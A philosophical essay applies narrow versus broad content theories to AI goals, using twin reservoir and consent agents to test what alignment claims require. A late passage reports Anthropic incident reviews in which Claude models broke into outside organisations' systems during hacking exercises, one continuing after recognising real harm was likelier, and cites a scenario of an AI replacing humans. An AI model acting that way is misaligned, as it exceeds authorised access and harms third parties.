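# Narrow content theories as accounts of an AI system's goals

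## Twin Earth and what a goal is about (1975–1979)

Narrow content is the part of what a thought or desire represents that depends only on the inner make-up of whoever has it. Philosophers began to argue about it in the late 1970s, after Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had given reasons to think that what people believe and want also depends on their surroundings. The same dispute arises for artificial systems. Suppose engineers build two internally identical AI agents, with the same program, weights (the numbers that training sets) and activity, which learn and work in surroundings that differ in a way neither can detect. Do they want the same thing? Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, counts a system's goals among the things that safety researchers might learn by examining its internal processes, but examining these two agents in that way would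 reveal no difference between them.

A goal state is an inner state of a system that steers its choices towards some outcome. The content of a state is what the state is about; for a goal, this is what it is a goal of. A belief's truth condition is what has to be the case for the belief to be true, and a goal's satisfaction condition is what has to be the case for the system to have achieved it. A duplicate of a system has exactly the same inner properties, whatever its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* gives the example of a penny, whose shape is an inner property but whose being in someone's pocket is not. Content is narrow if inner properties alone fix it, so that all duplicates share it, and broad (or "wide") if it depends partly on the physical or social surroundings.

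We can call a state a goal without assuming that AI systems have minds. Chalmers points out that even a thermostat plausibly has a goal in this sense (a temperature of 70 degrees), whether or not it has desires.

### The liquid on Twin Earth

In 1975, Putnam argued against two assumptions about words that he found in the traditional theory of meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* associates both with Gottlob Frege. The first is that knowing what a word means consists in being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. Together they imply that two speakers in the same inner state apply their words to the same things.

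Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth, with a duplicate of every inhabitant, except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is XYZ, a substance that has a different structure from H2O but that people cannot tell from water in everyday use. The year is 1750, and no chemist on either planet knows what the local liquid consists of. Oscar lives on Earth and his duplicate, Twin Oscar, lives on Twin Earth. Both say "water", and both would agree that water is wet. But Twin Oscar has never seen, drunk or talked about H2O, and it is hard to see how his word could refer to it. Oscar's word refers to H2O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ.

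According to Putnam, the extensions differ because speakers intend "water" to name a natural kind, a kind whose instances share a hidden nature that explains how they look and behave. Speakers pick out the kind by the samples around them, and something counts as water if it is the same liquid as those samples. Chemists may take a long time to find out what makes two liquids the same, but the samples on Earth were already H2O in 1750. So the twins' inner states match but the extensions of their words differ, and the two assumptions cannot both be true. Putnam gave up the first. The extension depends on what the samples actually are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if Earth's lakes had held a mixture of H2O and XYZ, the English word would have covered both, and the twins' words would have had the same extension.

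Burge extended the argument from words to goals in *Other Bodies* (1982). A man called Adam hopes that there is some water within twenty miles, while Adam's counterpart, who utters the same sounds, hopes that there is some "twater", Burge's name for XYZ. Burge denies that the two share a single hope directed at different stuff, though he allows that some cases work that way. For example, Alfred believes of an apple that it is wholesome. If someone swaps in an apple that looks the same but is rotten inside, Alfred's belief becomes false, although the way Alfred thinks hasn't changed. Burge thinks water is different because, in a report of what Adam hopes for, the word "water" conveys how Adam thinks of the stuff, and replacing it with "H2O" could make the report false. Putnam had compared "water" to words like "here" and "I", which keep their meaning while their reference shifts with the speaker.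 Burge rejected the comparison because "water", as English speakers use it, applies to the same stuff wherever they are. If Putnam's comparison holds, there is an obvious candidate for something the twins share, roughly "the liquid around here". Burge's objection, if correct, rules out that candidate.

An AI version is easy to set up. A reservoir agent works the valves and pumps at a dam and has the goal "keep the reservoir full of water". Engineers on Twin Earth, where the watery stuff is XYZ, built its duplicate. The two agents get the same sensor readings and send the same commands. By the reasoning above, the first has a goal about H2O and the second a goal about XYZ. A reservoir brimming with XYZ would leave the first agent's goal unachieved, and no gauge would show it. (The agents also look after two different reservoirs, but that is a difference of the apple sort.)

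The example works only if the agent is ignorant of chemistry. If it had read Earth's textbooks, its weights would carry traces of "H2O" and its counterpart's would carry traces of "XYZ", so the two would no longer be duplicates. The reservoir agent has therefore learned from level readings, valve logs and instructions that never mention what water consists of. Its engineers may know, just as the ignorant twins in *Other Bodies* live among people who know. Copying an agent's weights to a second data centre doesn't create a Twin Earth duplicate, because both copies have the same training behind them, whereas the agent on Twin Earth arrived at the same weights through training that involved XYZ.

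The reservoir agent is a better example than Oscar in one respect. Human bodies consist largely of water, so Twin Oscar, with XYZ in every cell, cannot be an exact duplicate of Oscar. Burge conceded this but thought it did not harm the argument, which can be rerun with aluminium or elms, since Burge's Adam does not ingest them. The argument needs no such change for the reservoir agent, because its computing circuits contain no water, though its cooling pipes may.

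Some philosophers dispute Putnam's verdict on the original case. Eddy Zemach objected in 1976 that pointing at a liquid "around here" could not have isolated H2O before modern chemistry, and D. H. Mellor added that people choose their samples to fit what they already know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that experimental philosophers who tested such stories found conflicting intuitions. *Externalism without Essentialism* later argued that Putnam came to reject Saul Kripke's doctrine that kinds have essences, and that the Twin Earth verdict loses its support without that doctrine.

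Oscar means to talk about whatever shares the hidden nature of the samples, but it is not obvious that anything in a reservoir controller trained on level readings corresponds to that intention. If nothing does, the controller's goal may concern any liquid that behaves like water, and then the two agents have the same goal. Some goals seem immune to Putnam's treatment in any case. In *Twin-Earthability and Internalism*, Chalmers contrasts "water" with "zero". If twins on two planets do not defer to anyone about the meaning of "zero", no hidden difference between the planets could make their words stand for different numbers. An agent's goal of keeping a count at zero would therefore not depend on the chemistry of its planet.

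### Arthritis in the thigh

The second thought experiment depends on deference, which means letting other speakers or experts settle what one's own word or concept applies to. Burge (1979) develops the experiment in three steps in *Individualism and the mental*.

In the first, a patient has many beliefs about arthritis, most of them ordinary. He believes that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, drops the belief, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

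The second step is to imagine the same life in a different community. Up to the moment he first tells the doctor of his fear, the patient has the same diseases, pains and inner workings, and he hears and says the same words at the same times. But in this community, doctors, lexicographers and informed laymen also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, so the use of the word that was a mistake in the first step is standard here.

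In the third step, Burge interprets the second. In the imagined community, the word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, and the patient has no other word that does. It is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. So instead of believing that he has arthritis in his thigh, he believes something else, which may well be true. His inner history is the same in both cases but his beliefs differ, and Burge attributes the difference to the social environment.

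In Burge's story, only other people's use of a word changes, while the ailment in the thigh and the physical surroundings stay the same. Putnam's story depends on a difference in the liquid itself, since nobody on either planet in 1750 has the relevant knowledge. Burge's argument applies more widely because it doesn't require a hidden nature. Burge thought it would work equally well with words for artefacts, colours, social roles and actions, and later examples include sofas and contracts.

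A consent agent recruits patients for clinical trials and has the goal "enrol only those who consent". It knows that consent has to come before enrolment, that a patient can withdraw it, and that a threat makes it void, but not that consent requires understanding the risks. So it enrols a patient who signs willingly but believes the trial drug is a proven cure. A duplicate agent learned from exactly the same text, but in a society where doctors, lawyers and dictionaries count any willing signature as "consent". It enrols the same sort of patient, from the same internal causes. If Burge's reasoning about contracts also applies to consent, the first agent has failed at its own goal and the duplicate has not.

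Whether it does apply depends on whether a machine can defer. Burge's patient accepts correction at once, which is good evidence that he meant to speak of arthritis. If an ethics board told the consent agent that a signature is not enough, and the agent changed its practice, it would be doing much as the patient did. (Its duplicate would respond to the same message in the same way, so both are ready to defer, but they defer to different usage.) An agent that went on counting signatures despite correction would be a much weaker candidate. Burge's account also requires more than a readiness to change course, since it concerns people who have taken on responsibility for the conventions of their language. It is unclear what would amount to that in an AI system. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) defends the view that surroundings help to fix the content of AI systems, but warns against applying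 theories built for human beings without modification, because the systems' ties to their environment and to society are so different from ours.

### Do the duplicates share a goal?

Philosophers have responded to the two thought experiments in three ways, which lead to different conclusions about the agents. Burge, Robert Stalnaker and Robert A. Wilson hold that all or nearly all content is broad. On their view, the two reservoir agents have different goals and do not share a goal in any other useful sense.

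Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal hold that the examples do not show any content to be broad. Segal points out that people reason and act with concepts such as phlogiston and ghost, which refer to nothing in the world. This suggests that reasoning and action never needed a contribution from outside the thinker. In the arthritis case, these critics say that the patient has his own concept, which also covers ailments in the thigh, and has attached the wrong public word to it. On this view, the consent agent and its duplicate would both have the goal of enrolling only willing signatories. That description is natural for a machine whose only dealings with consent are signatures, but less so for one that accepts the board's correction, because an agent that had wanted willing signatories all along would have had no reason to change its practice. Burge admits that someone who half understands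 a notion also has some other content that roughly captures that understanding.

That admission leaves room for the third response, that many states have both a broad and a narrow content. Jerry Fodor defended it in the 1980s, arguing that the causes of behaviour must lie inside the agent. Brian Loar also defended it then, using Burge's own example to argue for narrow content. Chalmers now holds this view of all mental states, and suggests that narrow content may be enough for many of the purposes people have in interpreting AI systems. On this response, the two reservoir agents share a goal in one sense but not in another, so it matters which sense a given claim about an agent requires.

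### Four kinds of alignment claim

People who say that an AI system's goals are in order may be making any of four claims. One is a prediction about how the system will behave, such as that the reservoir agent will open the inlet whenever the level drops below nine tenths. The duplicates cause little trouble for this kind of claim, since they send the same commands when they get the same readings.

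A claim of persistence is that a goal has not changed, for instance that the consent agent still has the goal it had before last month's update. Such a claim might be false even if the agent's weights have not changed. Burge has also described a traveller who moves to Twin Earth and, after long enough among XYZ, gradually starts to have thoughts about XYZ without noticing the change. If that can happen to a person, a reservoir agent that spends years on Twin Earth with frozen weights might acquire a new broad goal in the same way.

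To claim sharing is to say that a system's goal is the same as ours, for example that what the consent agent aims at under the name "consent" is what the ethics board means by the word. Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that many uses of AI depend on such a match, and that a system's use of our words does not guarantee one. When a credit-scoring system prints "Lucie is high risk", the output need not mean that Lucie is high risk. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a forum post on the views of the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a worse case, in which an AI cares about keeping "humans" around but its conception of humans does not match ours, so it replaces us with something that takes fewer resources to keep. On Burge's argument, a consent agent that defers to others about what "consent" means may share the board's goal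 in the broad sense, but this protects patients less than it sounds, because the agent may still enrol people who have not consented.

Finally, a claim that a goal has been achieved concerns what would fulfil it. The reservoir agent achieves its goal when the reservoir is full of H2O. Suppose a town on Twin Earth buys the agent built on Earth. On the externalist account, the agent's goal is still about H2O when it arrives, because what the goal is about depends on where the agent acquired it as well as on where the agent now works. The town would have its full reservoir from the first day, but the agent's goal would remain unachieved because the reservoir would hold XYZ.

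## Does predicting behaviour need only inner content? (1978–1991)

We can predict the reservoir agent's next command without knowing the reservoir's chemistry, because the agent's duplicate on Twin Earth responds to the same readings with the same commands. Some philosophers drew from such cases the much more general conclusion that a science of behaviour has no use for broad content.

Stephen Stich put forward the simplest version in 1978. His "autonomy principle", as Baker explains in *Content and Context* (1994), restricts psychological explanations to properties that depend only on the current inner make-up of whatever has them. The argument for it imagines a replacement:

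1. If an exact duplicate took an agent's place, it would do there whatever the agent would have done.
2. So a property that the agent has and the duplicate lacks makes no difference to what the agent does.
3. Psychology explains what agents do.
4. So psychology should ignore any property that duplicates need not share.

The properties to ignore include the agent's history and, if Putnam and Burge are right, what its goals are about. If an accident this morning produced a machine exactly like the reservoir agent but with no training, under Stich's principle we would treat the two alike.

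Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion in 1980 from a theory of how thinking works, and called it methodological solipsism. (Solipsism is the doctrine that nothing exists except one's own mind. Fodor believed in the outside world, but thought that psychologists could study thinking without looking at it.) The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Mental processes are computations on inner representations.
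2. A computation responds only to the form of a representation, and has no access to what the representation means or refers to. This is Fodor's "formality condition".
3. The form of a representation is an inner property, so duplicates share it.
4. So if content helps to explain behaviour, it must be content that duplicates share.

Fodor admitted that he had only an intuitive notion of form. Form is easier to define for an AI system, because the system multiplies and adds numbers, and a gauge in XYZ gives it the same numbers as a gauge in water. The first premise, a bold hypothesis about people, is also plainly true of the reservoir agent.

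The conclusion is conditional, and Stich and Fodor responded to it differently. According to Egan's *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999), Stich had concluded by 1983 that a mature science of the mind would do without content altogether. Fodor wanted to keep explaining behaviour by what people believe and want, so he needed a kind of content that duplicates share. He eventually proposed a function from contexts to contents.

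### The causal-powers argument

Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987) contains an argument that does not depend on the mind being a computer. Combining the reconstructions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and in Egan's *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* (1991) gives:

1. Beliefs and desires cause behaviour, and they do so because of their content.
2. A science that looks for causes sorts things by their causal powers.
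3. A thing's causal powers depend only on its local microstructure (for a mental state, on the brain), so duplicates have the same ones.
4. Duplicates can differ in broad content.
5. So the content by which psychology sorts beliefs and desires must be narrow.

Fodor decides whether two things have the same causal powers by comparing their effects across contexts. If you can lift a loose chair and your friend can't lift it after someone has nailed it to the floor, that doesn't show you are stronger, because the two of you weren't tested under the same conditions.

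The two reservoir agents have the same abilities by this test. If we put the Earth-built agent in charge of the dam on Twin Earth, it will deliver XYZ, as its duplicate did, and the duplicate will deliver water if we bring it here. While each stays at home, only one of them delivers water, but that is because different liquids flow in the two rivers.

Fodor compares sorting mental states by broad content to an absurd way of sorting particles. Every particle in the universe counts as an H-particle while a certain dime of his lies heads up, and as a T-particle while it lies tails up. Turning the dime over converts every particle, but physicists would ignore the change because it makes no difference to what any particle does.

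One objection is that the twins' desires must have different effects, because Oscar asks for water and Twin Oscar asks for something else. Fodor replied that the twins' brain states also cause those requests, so by the same reasoning their brain states would have to differ in kind, which nobody believes.

Egan shows what is wrong with this reply with an example of two answering machines. A company sells the singles market a machine that answers calls with "I love you", and sells a physically identical one to the Isle of View Hotel. The machines make the same sounds, but a linguist would count two messages, while an engineer would count one type of machine. These counts are consistent because the message depends on the setting. So the twins can make different requests from identical brain states. But Egan points out that the objection also fails, because it assumes that different requests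 must come from different kinds of desire. Whether the desire or the surroundings explain the difference has to be argued case by case. With "delivers water", the surroundings explain all of it.

### Local causes, normal environments and the theory of vision

Burge rejected the premise that causal powers depend only on local microstructure. He agreed with Fodor that causation is local, so the liquid on Twin Earth can affect Twin Oscar's mind only by affecting his body. Fodor had inferred that if the twins' mental states differed while their bodies matched, the liquid would have to affect the mind through some mysterious mechanism that bypassed the nervous system. Burge replied that the surroundings can help determine how we classify a state without acting on it in any special way. Egan agrees with Burge on this point and adds examples from other sciences. Geologists distinguish igneous from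 sedimentary rocks by their origins. If animals identical to pterodactyls evolved again from different ancestors, biologists would count them as a new species.

Burge also questioned the comparison across contexts in a 1989 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that we usually identify causal powers relative to a normal environment. For example, if a creature had an organ for pumping waste that was so like a heart that a surgeon could swap the two, it would still be reasonable to call them different organs.

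That seems right about hearts, but an AI agent's normal environment is less clear. Engineers can copy an agent into a new setting in minutes, and safety testers often want to know what it would do in settings absent from its training. Fodor's comparison is the useful one for that purpose, but it requires evidence from more than one context, and good behaviour at one dam is evidence about that context only.

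Burge's other argument drew on David Marr's theory of vision (1982), which describes how the visual system works out the three-dimensional shapes of things from flat images on the retina. The system can do this only by using assumptions that hold in our world, such as that most moving objects are rigid. Burge took the theory to identify visual states by what they represent, and took them to represent whatever normally causes them, such as an edge or a certain depth. But in a world with different optical laws, something else might cause the same activity in the eyes and nerves. The same inner states would then represent something else, so the theory would classify them differently. Burge concluded that at least one successful part of psychology isn't narrow.

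Egan replies by imagining someone who moves into such a world. On Burge's reading, Marr's theory would no longer be true of this person's visual system, even though the system would still compute the same mathematical functions by the same methods. That is hard to believe of a theory meant to describe the mechanisms of vision. Egan thinks talk of depth and edges is part of how the theory is presented, and that such talk explains why computing those functions amounts to seeing in a world like ours.

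Egan later adapted an example from Martin Davies to make the same point. A component called the "visex" computes depth from the difference between the images in the two eyes. A physically identical component in another creature's hearing, the "audex", computes a property of sounds. Swapping the two would not change either creature's behaviour. Egan suspects there is a real case, because the first filter in Marr's theory is essentially a device for smoothing curves, and each of the senses probably contains one. A theory that ignores the surroundings can treat all these devices as one kind of mechanism, so its generalisations cover more cases. Similarly, "opens the inlet when the reading falls below nine tenths" is true of the reservoir agent on either planet, and would still be true if the agent were at a tank of brine.

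But Egan denies that this defence of narrow states supports narrow content. On Egan's view, a computational state has no content essentially. Researchers assign it content to explain how it helps an organism cope with the world, and broad content usually serves that purpose best. Gabriel Segal had proposed that the states in Marr's theory have narrow content, which is the same in every environment. Egan objects that such content would have to list every possible normal cause of the state, and that so long a list would explain nothing that the mathematics didn't already explain. If Egan is right, we can predict the reservoir agent's commands from its program and its readings without assigning its goal any content, broad or narrow.

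### Planets and jade

Fodor accepted that scientists use many properties that depend on a thing's surroundings. A planet is a planet because it orbits a star, so one of two identical lumps of rock could be a planet while the other is not. Astronomers have good reason to care about this difference, since a planet's orbit affects what it can collide with. Fodor therefore had to explain why broad content can't affect causal powers if being a planet can.

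By 1991 he had also conceded that comparing effects across contexts does not rule out broad content. Wherever they speak, Oscar requests water and Twin Oscar requests XYZ. The same applies to the reservoir agents if we describe what they try to deliver rather than what they deliver. The Earth-built agent no longer delivers water once it works on Twin Earth, but on the externalist account it still tries to, at least for a while, because its goal is still about H2O.

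Fodor therefore offered a new argument. Baker sets out its skeleton, which with Fodor's new test filled in becomes:

1. Every science sorts states by their causal powers.
2. The psychology of belief and desire sorts states by their content.
3. A difference between two causes is a difference in causal power only if its connection with the difference between their effects is not a conceptual truth (one that follows from the concepts involved).
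4. It is a conceptual truth that thoughts about water lead to actions directed at water, where thoughts about XYZ lead to actions directed at XYZ.
5. So a difference in broad content is not a relevant difference in causal power, and psychology must sort states by narrow content.

In Fodor's example, thinking about topology gives people headaches. That would be a discovery, because nothing in the concept of topology implies it. But we learn nothing about the world from being told that an agent with a goal about H2O tries to deliver H2O and one with a goal about XYZ tries to deliver XYZ.

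Baker replies with an example about a quiz show. In English, "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. In another community, the same-sounding word covers only jadeite. Two contestants on matching shows, one from each community, are duplicates until the audience reacts to their answers. Neither knows that there are two minerals. The host holds up a piece of nephrite and asks what it is, and both say "The stone is jade". The English speaker wins the grand prize and the other contestant loses, because their beliefs have different truth conditions. No conceptual truth connects having a belief with certain truth conditions to winning a prize, so broad content passes Fodor's test.

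A critic will want to swap the contestants, since the second would presumably win in front of the first one's judges. Baker replies that a strict swap test would also imply that being a planet does not affect causal powers. If a lump of rock that is not a planet took the place of an identical lump that is one, it would orbit the star and be a planet. Baker also finds a contradiction in Fodor's position. Fodor says that causal powers depend only on local microstructure, that being a planet affects causal powers, and that a planet could have the same microstructure as something that is not a planet. These can't all be true, and Baker would give up the first. Fodor might want to keep it for minds alone, arguing that psychological laws operate through mechanisms in the brain. But a mechanism does not determine which process it carries out. Baker points out that a cash machine's mechanism could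 just as well print slips that tell a manager which employees to lay off.

Baker claims only that Fodor has found no metaphysical reason to keep broad content out of psychology, and the example of the planets seems to establish that. It doesn't settle whether anyone needs broad content to make a prediction. A forecaster who knew the contestants' inner states and each panel's rules for awarding prizes could have predicted the applause and the groans without considering what either contestant's belief was about. Baker replies that translators at an international quiz might judge each answer by the contestant's own language, and then the second contestant would lose in front of the same panel. The duplicates would get different results because the panel looks into where each of them learned to speak. Fodor had dropped the idea that narrow content matters for psychology by 1995, as the Stanford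 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

### Consent and harm

People who worry about AI systems usually want to know whether an agent will obtain consent or harm someone, rather than which valve commands it will send. These descriptions of behaviour are broad. When the consent agent and its duplicate each file a willing signature from a patient who misunderstands the risks, only the duplicate has obtained what its society calls consent. We may therefore seem to need broad content to predict the behaviour that matters.

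Christopher Peacocke argued for something close to this in 1994. Psychologists often want to explain why someone is in a state that involves a relation to the environment, and Peacocke thought that only states of the same sort could explain it. Egan calls this constraint unjustified. A theory can describe the inner mechanism narrowly, describe the surroundings separately, and derive the broad result from both. Egan considers this separation a hallmark of science since Galileo, because it also lets us work out what would have happened in other surroundings.

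We can predict what the consent agent will do by combining a narrow fact about it with facts about its surroundings. The narrow fact is that it enrols anyone who signs willingly. The surrounding facts are that consent requires understanding and that this patient believes the trial drug is a proven cure. It follows that the agent will enrol someone who has not consented. We can predict this without deciding whether the agent's goal is about consent or about willing signatures. If we had known only the broad description, that its goal was to enrol only those who consent, we would have wrongly expected it to turn the patient away. Predictions of harm also combine narrow facts with facts about the surroundings. For example, whether opening a spillway harms anyone depends on who is camping downstream.

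Broad content predicts behaviour better over longer periods. Suppose the consent agent defers to the ethics board. We can then predict that it will eventually check whether patients understand the risks and that its duplicate will not, although nothing inside either agent currently corresponds to this difference. For this prediction, we only need to know that the first agent means by "consent" what its society means. Someone who prefers Egan's method can instead use two separate facts, that the agent accepts correction and that the board has a certain standard. This version is longer but safer, because it shows that the prediction fails if the correction never arrives.

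Companies that report on their own systems also describe behaviour broadly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts certain actions of the company's Claude models into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have. The same keystrokes on a mock-up of the website would not have counted in that category. Anthropic also says that the cases had minimal impact, which is another fact about the surroundings.

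An earlier assessment, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), comes closer to a twin case. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems while being tested on their hacking skills. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the open internet. By Anthropic's account, the models kept to the exercises they had been set, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. The same sequence of commands could therefore be described as "attacks a practice target" or "breaks into a stranger's computer". Someone who predicted that the models would attack what the exercise seemed to offer would have been right in these four cases, but could not have foreseen the harm without knowing about the internet connection.

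The models were not exact duplicates of models in a working simulation, because contact with the real internet leaves signs in what a model receives. Anthropic looked for further incidents by searching about 481 million transcripts for such signs, including public IP addresses. Its researchers also edited one transcript to add stronger signs that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 continued attacking, although it recognised that real harm was now more likely. The experiment changed what the model had reason to believe, which is internal to the model, and this is more useful to vary than its actual surroundings when predicting what it will do. The result comes from a single transcript, but it suggests that whether the model held back depended less on whether it believed it was in a simulation than one might have hoped.

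### Interpreting AI systems without their surroundings

Chalmers treats externalism as an obstacle to interpreting AI systems. If the content of a system's goals and beliefs depends on its environment, a complete record of its weights and activity is not enough for a researcher to identify them. This would make it harder to build what Chalmers calls a thought logger, a device that lists a system's goals and beliefs as they occur.

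Chalmers suggests three ways around the obstacle. Researchers could include facts about the environment in the data they use to interpret the system, though it is not obvious how to specify these facts, and some may be unknown. They could restrict themselves to narrow content. Or they could use environmental facts where they have them and fairly narrow descriptions elsewhere, saying "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". He expects this substitution to lose little explanatory power.

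His confidence makes sense given what he wants interpretation for. Ascribing goals and beliefs to a system helps us predict what it will do, because a system that wants something tends to do what it believes will bring it about. That principle works just as well for an agent that wants the reservoir full of "the clear liquid around here". Burge, as we saw, denied that a phrase like this captures what "water" means, but we don't need it to in order to predict valve commands. Chalmers grants that an explanation in terms of algorithms will often predict better than one in terms of goals, which fits Egan's view that computational states can play their role without content. But he thinks such an explanation may be too hard for people to follow and won't show them why the system acted as it did.

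A replacement for "consent" is harder to choose. We might say that the agent wants "a willing signature" or "whatever people around here call consent". Both descriptions fit everything the agent has done so far, but they lead to different predictions once the ethics board objects. We would need evidence about whether the agent defers before choosing between them.

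## Conceptual role and two-factor theories (1977–1992)

"The clear liquid around here" is one attempt to state what the two reservoir agents share. Conceptual role semantics explains what they share without a paraphrase. On this theory, a representation gets its meaning from how a system uses it: what the system infers from it, what leads the system to infer it, and which decisions it leads to. The two agents use their representations in the same way, so they share any meaning that comes from use.

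Conceptual role semantics goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word is its use. In the 1970s, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Hartry Field applied this view to thoughts, while cognitive scientists developed something similar under the name "procedural semantics". Ned Block's *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986) set out what the approach could explain, though Block admitted that it was more a framework than a finished theory. One attraction, described in Block's *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997), is that the approach fits the way people learn theoretical terms. Physics students learn "force" and "mass" by using them together to solve problems, because the terms have no definitions in independent words.

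### What belongs to a role

Block gives the example of a symbol, "→", in the inner code of some thinking system. Suppose the system has stored FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. The arrow means "if … then" if the system treats the stored sentence in ways like these:

- When it also has FELIX IS A CAT, it tends to write FELIX IS AN ANIMAL.
- When it also has FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL, it tends to write FELIX IS NOT A CAT, and to refrain from writing FELIX IS A CAT.
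- When it has to find out whether Felix is an animal, it tends to search for FELIX IS A CAT.

No item on this list refers to what the arrow means. Block insists on this because a description of roles that relied on meanings could not explain where meanings come from. We can describe the reservoir agent's state RESERVOIR FULL the same way. A high water-level reading tends to produce this state, which in turn tends to produce the prediction that an open inlet will cause a spill. Together with the agent's goal, the state leads to a command to close the inlet.

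A conceptual role leaves out most of what a representation causes. Block compares it with the culinary role of herring, which includes only causes and effects connected with human dining, and so leaves out how herring affect what they eat and what eats them. Likewise, a state of the reservoir agent warms the processor and takes up memory, but neither effect is part of its conceptual role. Speed is not part of it either. If engineers moved the agent to a slower chip, it would take longer to reach the same conclusions, but its representations would keep their meanings.

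It is harder to say which inferences count. If you infer "dangerous" from "tiger" and your friend doesn't, you might mean different things by the word, or you might just disagree about tigers. One answer is to count only inferences that hold by definition. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, objects that there are too few of these to tell some words apart. Cats are grown-up kittens and dogs are grown-up puppies, but if we ignore the words themselves, the two patterns of inference are the same, so "cat" and "dog" would have the same meaning. If we count every inference instead, hardly any two people will mean the same thing by a word, so Block suggests replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity.

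Mistakes raise a related problem. The consent agent infers "this patient consented" from "this patient signed willingly". That inference might be part of what it means by "consent", or an error about consent. Saul Kripke made the same point with arithmetic: someone who answers "5" to "57 + 65" may be adding badly, or may be correctly computing a different function that matches addition everywhere else. The consent agent and its duplicate would accept the same corrections, but on Burge's account only one of them is making a mistake. So we can't tell which one is mistaken from their inner roles, even if we include the corrections they would later accept.

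Conceptual roles belong primarily to inner representations, and an agent's printed words inherit them. Block compares this with a computer that displays decimal digits but calculates in binary. If we ignore the translation steps, the "7" on the screen has the same role as the "111" inside. The translation need not be the obvious one. If you moved to a town where people had swapped the words "chair" and "chase", and you adapted your speech but not your thinking, you would say "chair" and think of a pursuit. Similarly, an agent that prints "consent" may be expressing an inner state with some other role, so we have to look at what produces the word and what follows from it.

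### Field's probabilities

Field proposed an exact test for sameness of role in 1977. Write P(A | C) for how confident a thinker would be in sentence A on the assumption that C is true. Then sentences A and B have the same conceptual role for that thinker if and only if

P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every other sentence C.

Fodor and LePore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, illustrate conceptual role with the thought that it is raining. Its role depends on how probable you would consider rain if the streets were wet, if the sun were out, if elephants had wings, and so on for everything else you can think.

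Suppose the reservoir agent has the two sentences "The reservoir is full" and "The water has reached the spillway". At this dam they are true at exactly the same times, but the agent has not learned that. Its probabilities might include these (the numbers are invented):

| On the assumption that … | "The reservoir is full" | "The water has reached the spillway" |
|---|---|---|
| the level gauge reads 100 per cent | 0.95 | 0.95 |
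| the inlet has been shut all month | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| elephants have wings | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| the spillway camera shows water going over | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The last row is enough to give the sentences different roles. This difference matters in practice because the agent may fail to close the inlet when the camera shows water going over. If the agent learns that the two sentences are true together, the probabilities in that row will become equal, but those in other rows will not. For instance, they should still differ on the assumption that engineers have raised the spillway by a metre. This makes the test for sameness of role very strict. The duplicate on Twin Earth has exactly the same table, although its sentences are about XYZ.

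Block calls Field's account suggestive but does not adopt it, partly because Block wants roles to consist of causes and effects, whereas Field defines them by probabilities (though Field evidently had in mind how new evidence affects a thinker's confidence). Block also thinks the account leaves out an important kind of reasoning, the step from a failed hypothesis to a new one, which Block counts as part of conceptual role. Suppose the level keeps falling although every valve is shut. The readings can raise the probability of "There is a leak" if the agent already has that sentence, but if it doesn't, adjusting the probabilities of its existing sentences will never produce the idea.

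Harman also objected that a thinker who only adjusts probabilities never changes its mind. Block finds this unpersuasive, since on Field's picture changing one's mind is just a change in confidence. But he takes seriously Harman's calculation that thirty pieces of evidence would require about a billion probabilities, one for each of the 2³⁰ combinations of true and false. No actual thinker keeps track of so many, so the formula must describe an idealised one. Block leaves open whether a theory of roles should idealise like this or stay close to how people actually reason, including their bad habits.

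The test has two further limits when applied to an AI system's goals. As Block later pointed out, it compares sentences within a single thinker, so we can't use it to determine whether the consent agent means by "consent" what the ethics board means unless we have some way of pairing the agent's sentences with the board's. And because the probabilities measure only confidence, an agent that wants the reservoir full and one that wants it empty could have identical tables. Block's broader notion of a role includes decision-making, so it allows for that difference.

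Fodor and LePore argued that probabilities could not be meanings, because they don't combine as meanings do. The meaning of "brown cow" depends on the meanings of "brown" and "cow". But you might think that cows and brown things are each unlikely to be dangerous, yet that a brown cow is very likely to be. The two low probabilities don't determine the high one. Block replied that on Field's account a sentence's role is a whole column of the table, not a single number. The column for "This cow is dangerous" includes its high probability on the assumption that the cow is brown. This answers the objection as stated, but only by making everything one believes about brown cows part of the role of "cow".

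### Roles that reach into the world

Block's conceptual roles, which he calls "short-armed", start with signals from the senses and end with movements of the body. For the reservoir agent, they start with gauge readings and end with valve commands. Harman's roles, which Block calls "long-armed", extend further. In a paper excerpted in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, Harman argues that a concept's role always involves things in the world, including things in the past and future. On this view, part of what makes a concept the concept of red is its use in perceiving red objects.

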